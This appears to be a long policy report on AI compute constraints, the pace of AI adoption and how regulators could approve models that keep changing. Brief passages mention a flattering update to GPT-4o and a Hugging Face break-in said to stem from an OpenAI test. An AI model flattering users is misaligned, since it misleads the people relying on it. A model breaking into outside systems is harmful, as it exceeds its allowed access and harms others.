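The 2030 date comes from Quartz (2026), which cites the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It is probably compatible with the January 2028 date, since the first buildings in a phase can start operating long before the last. If both dates hold, the first computing capacity will arrive about three years after the announcement, and 2 gigawatts will take up to six years.

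No delay is visible so far at Meta's site, but Epoch AI calls the completion date unclear, so there is no firm date to measure a delay against. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, so all 5 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion. The cost per gigawatt of server power is higher because cooling and other overheads use some of the site's power. Meta could stop at 2 gigawatts if its AI business disappointed investors.

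### Release in days, full use later

A provider can offer a new model to every account within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The provider's supply of chips limits how much people can use it, and the shortage is much worse for some uses than others. Kauf's slides plot a simple text answer on a scale of tenths of a watt-hour and an AI agent's task on a scale of tens of watt-hours.

Suppose a text answer takes 0.3 watt-hours and an agent's task takes 50. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asked for one text answer a day, the chips would draw an average of 15 megawatts, which a single medium-sized data centre could supply. If each user gave an agent one task a day, the average would be 2.5 gigawatts, more than Hyperion's first phase. Demand peaks at certain hours, so OpenAI would need more capacity than these averages. OpenAI could therefore improve every user's chatbot overnight,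 but it couldn't let everyone use agents heavily that quickly.

Providers therefore ration use, most obviously by price. Letting a model reason for longer can make a task up to 42 times as expensive, which gives customers who pay for each fragment of text a reason to use less. Subscribers usually face usage limits. Providers can also release a model in stages, as when GPT-6 reached paying ChatGPT users a day before everyone else. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of launching K3.

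The least noticeable method is to give users slightly less without removing any features, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code.

When chips are scarce, rationing access to a model slows the effects that depend on many people using it heavily, such as changes in employment. It protects much less against misuse, because one person with a subscription might find a serious flaw in widely used software on the day the model is released. No plausible shortage of chips would prevent that.

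### The same building with a better model

An existing data centre can run a new model, which is the simplest reply to the heavy-industry argument. Engineers load different weights onto the same chips, and by the next day the data centre can do something it couldn't do before.

Better methods can also reduce the need for construction. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro with a third as many weights. If each answer also took a third of the compute, a gigawatt of servers running the new model would do the work of three gigawatts running the old one. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the two gigawatts saved would be worth about $88 billion of construction, provided customers regard the two models as equivalent.

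However, an older building can't always house newer chips. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack, a cabinet of servers the size of a large refrigerator, will need as much power at its peak as 65 households. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027. Many existing data centres presumably lack the wiring and cooling for such racks. So a data centre can keep receiving better models for as long as its chips last, while its physical equipment becomes outdated.

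### Two years without new chips

If every developer were limited to the chips it has today, but methods became three times as efficient each year, effective compute (physical compute multiplied by efficiency) would reach three times today's level after one year and nine times after two.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips frozen, methods improve threefold a year | 3 | 9 |
| Chips frozen, methods improve half as fast | 1.7 | 3 |
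| Compute grows fourfold a year, methods threefold | 12 | 144 |

"Half as fast" is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each year brings a factor of √3. The third row uses the growth rates from the earlier example, in which better methods supplied 44% of the progress. A freeze would therefore remove slightly more than half of the progress, but the remainder would still be large.

The figure of threefold a year is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, which amounts to an eightfold gain in two years. Their confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the two-year gain could be as high as 28-fold or as low as about threefold.

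Under a hardware freeze, a developer could still increase the compute in a training run somewhat. Google trained PaLM for 50 days, and running the same chips for 100 days would have doubled the compute. A developer could also move chips from serving users to training. It could make such gains only once or twice, since a company can't run one training job for years or stop serving its customers.

There are good reasons to doubt that methods would keep improving at the old rate if developers' stock of chips stopped growing. Developers made the earlier improvements while that stock was growing very quickly, and they used many of the chips for experiments. Researchers still disagree about how far extra research labour can replace that compute. Some methods also help only in larger training runs, so a developer that couldn't do larger runs wouldn't benefit from them. Finally, some recent progress,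 such as longer reasoning, uses more compute per answer, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to take from other uses.

Growing demand from customers could also use up the efficiency gains. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve users and 40% for research and training. If better methods cut the compute per answer to a third and the number of answers stays the same, serving needs only 20% of the chips, which leaves 80% for research and training, twice as much as before. But if the number of answers also triples, serving still needs 60%, and no chips are freed for research and training. Kauf's slides show use of AI through OpenRouter rising several-fold between April 2025 and April 2026, so the second outcome looks more likely, though some of that growth may have come from customers switching from other services.

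AI itself might ease the limit that chips set. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 showed skill at choosing small experiments. If that skill carries over to large experiments, researchers would learn more each year from the same chips, but nobody has shown that the skill carries over.

A gain of three to nine times over two years seems a fair guess, with the lower half of that range more likely if the freeze covered experiments as well as training. Users would probably notice even a threefold gain, and it wouldn't include any gains from post-training or scaffolding on particular tasks.

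### How far ahead the capacity is visible

Data centres are much easier to anticipate than models. Epoch AI finds them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects to have identified most of the record-holding sites through 2028 (*Largest AI Data Center*), which gives about two years of warning at the end of 2026. The memory shortage limits server production through 2027, and turbine makers' order books contain firm plans as far as 2031, although orders don't show which turbines will power AI.

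The total is harder to forecast than the largest sites. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Some of them will never open. Companies in China have cancelled many projects, and planned sites in the Middle East have about ten times the region's current capacity, so one cancellation there could change the regional forecast. Epoch AI's estimates of individual sites can also be wrong. It partly infers their power from their cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate. The IEA's scenarios also differ widely after 2030.

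For the next two years or so, construction roughly determines how much compute the industry will have. That limits the size of the largest training runs and how many people can use a demanding model heavily at the same time. It doesn't determine how capable the industry's models will be, how often they change, or how a company divides its chips between serving users, training and experiments. A company can change that division within days, and satellite images wouldn't show it.

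The next year will help test whether the size of the largest data centre sets the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months, but it expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, until the second half of 2027. If the largest site sets the pace, the leading models should improve noticeably more slowly until then. The test is imperfect because other companies will keep adding chips at smaller sites. But if progress stays as fast as it was in 2026, it will be hard to argue that models improve only when a larger data centre opens.

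## Does fast release lead to fast use and fast effects?

A provider can offer a new model to a billion people within a day, but most of them won't immediately change how they work. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor built their essay *AI as Normal Technology* around this gap between release and use. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades. If they are right, governments have far more time to respond than release dates suggest. The evidence so far supports them on effects that need millions of people to change their habits, but not on effects that need only a few users.

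### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, the development of methods such as large language models, from innovation, the building of products that use them. Adoption follows, as people and firms decide whether to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads, and firms, laws and habits may have to change. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and what slows it down.

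| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps people at work | Models can do things that they can't yet do reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
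| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to organise work differently, give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained people. They learned how to do this by trial and error across many industries.

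Mistakes do more harm in safety-critical work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly there. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of the signals in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors usually do once they suspect an infection. Hospitals were already using the tool when its flaws came to light, so the example is better evidence that caution is needed than that adoption is slow.

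Self-driving cars are a better example of a slow process. They took more than two decades to develop, because each round of learning needed driving in more realistic conditions, and companies couldn't safely expand their trials all at once. By contrast, the program AlphaZero took only hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because it could learn by playing against itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor later answered common misreadings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They don't expect AI's abilities to stop improving, but they expect slow effects even if abilities improve quickly, because the main obstacles lie outside the model, where a better design can't remove them. They also say that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that the number of people who could use a feature is a poor guide to how many do. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models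 to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

What happened next in that example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. OpenAI's GPT-5 decided for the user when to reason at length, and use of reasoning rose dramatically. They rightly call this good product design, but it also means that a provider can sometimes remove an obstacle for everyone at once by changing a default, without users having to learn anything.

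They concede two points that matter for regulators. Their original essay leaves out military AI, and they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

### Counting firms and workers

The best official figures on firms' AI use come from the US Census Bureau. It surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups, and questions each group once every 12 weeks (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Only about one business in ten responds, so the results could be off if those that don't respond use AI more or less than those that do.

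The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about any business function, the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new name seems to have made little difference. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old wording, and 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two.

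Other researchers measure AI use in different ways. The payments company Ramp tracks which businesses in its transaction data paid for an AI product in a given month, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results, for example in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* covers individuals and has surveyed more than 40,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 over nine rounds.

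| Who uses AI | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, in any function in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Six-survey average to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
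| Organisations in McKinsey's survey, in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | August 2026 | 40.5% | Harvard University |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from whom the researchers asked. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and most firms are tiny. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when they weighted firms by number of employees. Use also varies by industry, with 39.7% of information-sector firms but only about 14% of retailers using AI in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

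The Census figures are the most useful for measuring speed. The share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 0.7 points a month. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by late 2029, though it could well happen sooner because new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their course than at the start. The leading models changed several times during those eleven months, but there is no sign of a jump in the data after any launch.

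### From an account to a reorganised firm

Access is the shallowest form of adoption, and it can grow extremely fast. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half for Muse, the company's personal AI agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about 2.6% of the two countries' population. The figure doesn't distinguish people who opened an account out of curiosity from people who let Muse do their shopping every week.

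Occasional use is much more common than heavy use. In the Harvard survey of August 2026, generative AI took up 5.3% of all work hours and saved workers 2.1% of their hours. Dividing these figures by the share of workers who use AI suggests that the average user spends about 13% of their working time with it, assuming users work average hours. In a 40-hour week, that is about five hours of use and two hours saved. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use it less, averaging 1.5 hours a week.

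These hours have grown. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a figure of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours for August 2024, so the share has risen at least 1.5-fold in two years and possibly tenfold. The growth hasn't been steady, though. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of hours for May 2026, both higher than in August 2026. The survey averages more than 4,000 respondents a round, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall of nearly five points in the share of workers. Summer holidays might explain part of it, or the August respondents may have differed in some way that the weighting missed.

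The tracker's researchers also calculate that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of comparison because personal computers were expensive while generative AI is often free, and because it doesn't account for how many hours people used each. Both points are fair, but price is one reason AI spreads differently, so it's odd to treat it only as a flaw in the comparison.

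Outsiders should be careful when using AI companies' usage data to find out what people do with AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten main tasks in their occupation they used AI for, and compared the answers with studies of chat logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The software that sorts chats has the text but usually not the user's job, so it puts a lawyer's contract and a nurse's report into the same general category. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task.

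Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Two people with the same job can therefore use AI very differently, and a model's abilities can't explain that difference.

Few firms have reorganised their work around AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI do so in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds of these firms use it only to help people with existing tasks, and 2% report that it has led them to cut jobs. In the Bureau's results for last winter, reported by Tabarrok, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. Yotzov and colleagues found that about nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity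 over three years.

Bonney and colleagues also found some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why effects are slow. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to have reduced employment. After the researchers controlled for this, the number of tasks workers did with AI made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and firms planning cuts may be more inclined to use AI. But it fits the history of electrification, in which redesigning factories mattered more than installing electric motors.

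These surveys ended by February 2026, before the strongest current models came out. In a later review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) still found small effects on employment and productivity, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers. They think most of the transition is still to come. Executives seem to agree. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

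### What still holds use back

Some firms use AI less than they could because it isn't good enough yet. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it sets for its staff. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The follow-up of 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), covered six models, and none of them met the staff standard on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

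Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model went from 65% to 82% between versions released ten weeks apart. Epoch AI is one small organisation that mostly does research, so the result is weak evidence about work in an insurance office. A tool that meets 82% of a standard may be well worth using if somebody checks its work, but the checking limits how much time it saves.

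In medicine, the law decides how much checking is required. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after the AI has made it up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

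These stages depend on the number of patients, not on elapsed time, so a popular service could get through them within weeks. They are also better at finding common problems than rare ones. If none of the first 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170, at the 95% confidence level (roughly three divided by the number of patients). That is probably acceptable for acne creams, but a state that wanted to let AI prescribe heart medicines would need a much larger trial.

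Public institutions can also refuse to adopt AI. In September 2026 New York City banned pupils in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These are the two largest school districts in the United States. Districts control their classrooms but not what pupils do on their phones at home, so the bans probably slow changes to teaching much more than they slow pupils' use of AI.

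Bick and colleagues suspect that confidentiality rules and modest technical skills explain why clerical workers use AI less than expected given their tasks. They think responsibility and liability may partly explain why use is also low in work that involves care or safety.

### Why programmers moved faster

Software development is the clearest case of fast uptake. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Anthropic sells Claude to programmers and was preparing to sell shares, so it has reasons to publish impressive figures, though misstatements in such a filing carry legal risk. In spring 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect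 on real software engineering seemed modest, but this was out of date within about a year.

Most of their speed limits are weak in programming. Programmers can run tests to find out within minutes whether code works, and can usually undo a mistake. Much of what a new colleague would need to know is in files the model can read. Nobody needs a licence to change a company's own code. Hospitals have the opposite conditions, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how quickly they will change.

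Even at Anthropic, the amount of code grew far more than the pace of progress, which METR thinks has only about doubled. One would expect this if other steps, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to build, sped up less.

### The case against "normal technology"

Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life*, suggests two ways AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. Factories had to change to suit electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to the workplace. And firms or countries that ignore the obstacles could outcompete careful ones, much as Uber disregarded taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and customers' preferences to restrain such firms. They note that self-driving companies with poor safety records, such as Cruise and Uber's own unit, lost out to the more cautious Waymo. The example is a good one, but it comes from an industry in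 which failures kill people on public roads, whereas customers of a careless accounting service may not notice its mistakes for years.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic objection. It accepts that institutions may absorb AI slowly, but attributes this to the institutions, not to AI, and argues that a slow change can still be unprecedented. It also argues that personal computers are the wrong comparison, because smartphones, search engines and social media took off in years, and that household surveys miss AI that companies use through an API.

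The first of these points seems correct, but it doesn't affect a regulator's timetable much. If the change takes 20 years, a government has 20 years to learn about it, however strange the result. The dispute over comparisons matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that transformation takes time but wrong by a factor of three about how much. The Census data are too recent to settle this.

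### When a few users are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because it came out of a test inside OpenAI. Their argument is also weaker for harms that a few people can cause.

Suppose 100 people want to attack a widely used program, and each has a 0.2% chance of finding a flaw they can exploit. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

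P = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100

or about 18%. Now suppose a new model raises each person's chance to 2%. P rises to 87%, although the number of attackers hasn't changed. These 100 people would be one in 12 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, so no survey of adoption would detect them. Productivity works differently, because a firm that doesn't use AI gets almost none of the benefit, whereas it can suffer from an attack whether it uses AI or not.

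Defence, by contrast, does depend on diffusion. One person can find a flaw, but every organisation that runs the program has to install the fix. Organisations are hurrying to fix flaws that AI has found, and hurried fixes can themselves break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes this possible side effect. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of hurried patching. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its own.

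If that explanation is right, other people's use of AI to look for flaws disrupted the NSA within months. But one confirmed case out of at least five outages is weak evidence of a general pattern.

Narayanan and Kapoor would respond by making society more resilient, and they advise governments, among other things, to help useful AI spread faster. In his slides, Narayanan argues that trying to keep strong models in few hands makes the eventual shock more sudden. Defenders with good AI tools could find flaws before attackers do. But by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, organisations take years to change how they work, and attackers can act in the meantime.

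### Which effects leave regulators time

| Effect | What has to happen first | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in employment and productivity across the economy | Firms reorganise their work | Years, judging by the 2026 surveys |
| AI making decisions in medicine or schools | A public body allows it | As much as that body wants |
| A change in a product that people already use | The provider updates it | About a day for GPT-4o |
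| Attacks on widely used software | A few capable people or agents get access | Possibly none |
| Faster AI research | The developer's own staff use the model | None, because use starts before release |

Regulators can watch AI's effects on jobs develop in official statistics. The Census Bureau publishes new figures on firms' AI use every two weeks. The number of functions firms use AI for may be the more useful figure to watch, since in Bonney and colleagues' results it seems to predict job losses better than the number of users does. For attacks and AI research, a regulator would have to act before release or rely on what developers report about their own use.

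The flattering version of GPT-4o affected hundreds of millions of people straight away because they already used ChatGPT. Updates will likewise immediately affect a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around an AI model. Slow adoption therefore gives regulators the most time now, while three quarters of American firms still don't use AI. Regulators will have less time each year as more people and firms come to depend on products that can change overnight.

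## What is an approval worth when the approved model keeps changing?

A point-in-time approval is permission given after one examination of one version of a product. It certifies that this version passed the tests the regulator required at the time. When the FDA approves a medicine, for example, it approves a particular formula made in a particular way, and a tablet taken ten years later should contain the same compound. A point-in-time approval loses value as the product in use differs more from the approved version, unless somebody notices and examines the product again.

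Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. An article in Just Security concedes that the comparison is imperfect, partly because a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula that scientists can test. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. If they were evenly spaced, an approval of the launch version would have described the product for about two months.

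Medicines are unusually static products, though. Regulators of aircraft, medical software and cars have dealt with changes after approval for years.

### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

US aviation rules divide changes to a certified design into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The manufacturer can make one under a method the FAA accepts, before it sends the agency any data. For a major change, the manufacturer has to show that the changed aircraft meets the rules, in principle today's rules rather than those that applied to the original certificate.

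The manufacturer can keep following older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant". A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check nearly the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

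The FAA decides which changes are significant, but it depends on what the manufacturer tells it and authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. Congressional investigators of the 737 MAX crashes found that Boeing had made the faulty control system much stronger during development without updating the safety assessment.

The aviation rule requires the FAA to consider each change in the context of all relevant earlier changes, which would be very useful for AI. Suppose a developer makes ten updates and each raises a model's score on a hacking test by 5%. No single update looks significant, but together they raise the score by 63%.

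The FDA treats medical devices differently from medicines. A manufacturer normally has to submit a device again if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first judges whether a change meets these criteria and records its reasons. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

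That is a slow cycle for software that improves with new data, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve future changes in advance. Along with the device, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned modifications, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. If the company wants the software to find tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

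This seems to be the best existing model for frequent AI updates, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot like ChatGPT, which lacks the single purpose and agreed measure of success that stroke software has. A plan also depends on the quality of its tests. The flattering GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's own tests, so it would probably have passed under a plan built around them.

A third arrangement applies to cars, under UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan use for vehicle software updates. Before a manufacturer can get approval for a new type of car, an authority has to certify its system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer decides whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as the braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer has to notify the authority, which either accepts that the car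 still complies or demands a new test report. Otherwise the manufacturer can send out the update and keep a record.

Regulation 156 also provides for an identification number for software that is relevant to an approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approved version. AI providers mostly don't supply a similar way to link the model they serve to the model that was tested.

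In all three industries, the manufacturer is usually the first to judge whether a change matters, but regulators check that judgement differently. The FAA decides whether the change is significant, the FDA agrees limits on changes beforehand, and the vehicle authority inspects the manufacturer's process for deciding.

### How European law treats a model's later versions

The EU AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) without prior approval. They have to document the model, and developers of the most powerful models also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

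Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins with its main training run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. An update therefore doesn't create a new model that needs its own paperwork, but the developer's duties continue to apply to each version. Nobody has to decide, for example, which of GPT-4o's updates were new models.

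A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act makes those duties more specific. Developers who sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They have to update the report if a change to the model undermines their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include further post-training, new tools and more computation at run time. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. This rule comes closer than any other in force to covering every way a model can change. But the developer decides whether its own reasons still hold, and Meta declined to sign the code.

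### The one-third test

The guidelines also treat anyone who modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission calls this test indicative and acknowledges that few modifications would currently meet it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 calculations and publishes the weights. The threshold for a modifier is then 10^25.

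| What another company does to the model | Extra training compute | Share of the original | Becomes the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the main run on new data | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |
| Trains it to reason at length | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | No |
| Fine-tunes it on a specialist skill | 3 × 10^23 | 1% | No |
| Fine-tunes it to use a web browser | 3 × 10^21 | 0.01% | No |
| Writes better scaffolding | 0 | 0% | No |
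| Makes it reason for longer | 0 | 0% | No |

The 1% case shows the problem most clearly. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning of about that size often improved results on particular tasks as much as using five times the training compute. On such a task, the modified model would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 calculations. The gain would equal that from 1.2 × 10^26 extra calculations, 400 times what the modifier used, but only the 1% would count under the test. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less compute.

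Several companies could also each add 20% in turn, and none of them would pass a third even though together they had added 60%.

The guidelines make an exception when the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used. The threshold for a model in the stricter class is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company that trained the model to reason would become its provider, because 6 × 10^24 is above that threshold. Two companies could do identical work and have different duties because one of them knew less about the original model.

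The compute test lets a company work out whether the rules apply to it before it starts modifying a model. It is also a reasonable way to spare small firms, so a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its old contracts doesn't need a safety department. But the amount of compute used is a poor guide to which modifications are dangerous.

### State laws and the federal review

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

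Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but it doesn't have to wait for anybody to read the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would define both "material modification" and "substantial modification", according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The meaning of "substantially modified" looks like one of the more important details.

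Massachusetts may go further. In July its Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version has no such requirement, and the bill will lapse if the two chambers don't agree on a text by 5 January.

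Federal law has no approval requirement, but in practice there is something close to one. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

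When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 later in June, Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration also approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

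A trigger based on ability suits AI better than one based on compute, because a test can detect an ability that took almost no compute to add. But this test covers only hacking, and the order contains no rule for updates to a model already in use. The detailed framework might have one, but the White House finalised it in August and had not published it by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Senators have had to ask the administration which officials decide on a model's release and on its "continued deployment" (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

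### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that Congress now has three serious proposals on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
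|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Approval before release | Always required | Government can block a release | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Binding federal safety standards | Models need a licence | Yes | No |

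MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), comes closest to the FDA's treatment of medicines. How well it worked would depend mainly on which updates needed a new licence. If every update needed one, ChatGPT's fortnightly changes would have to queue for approval. If only new main training runs needed one, a developer could use post-training and scaffolding to add abilities to a licensed model without a new licence.

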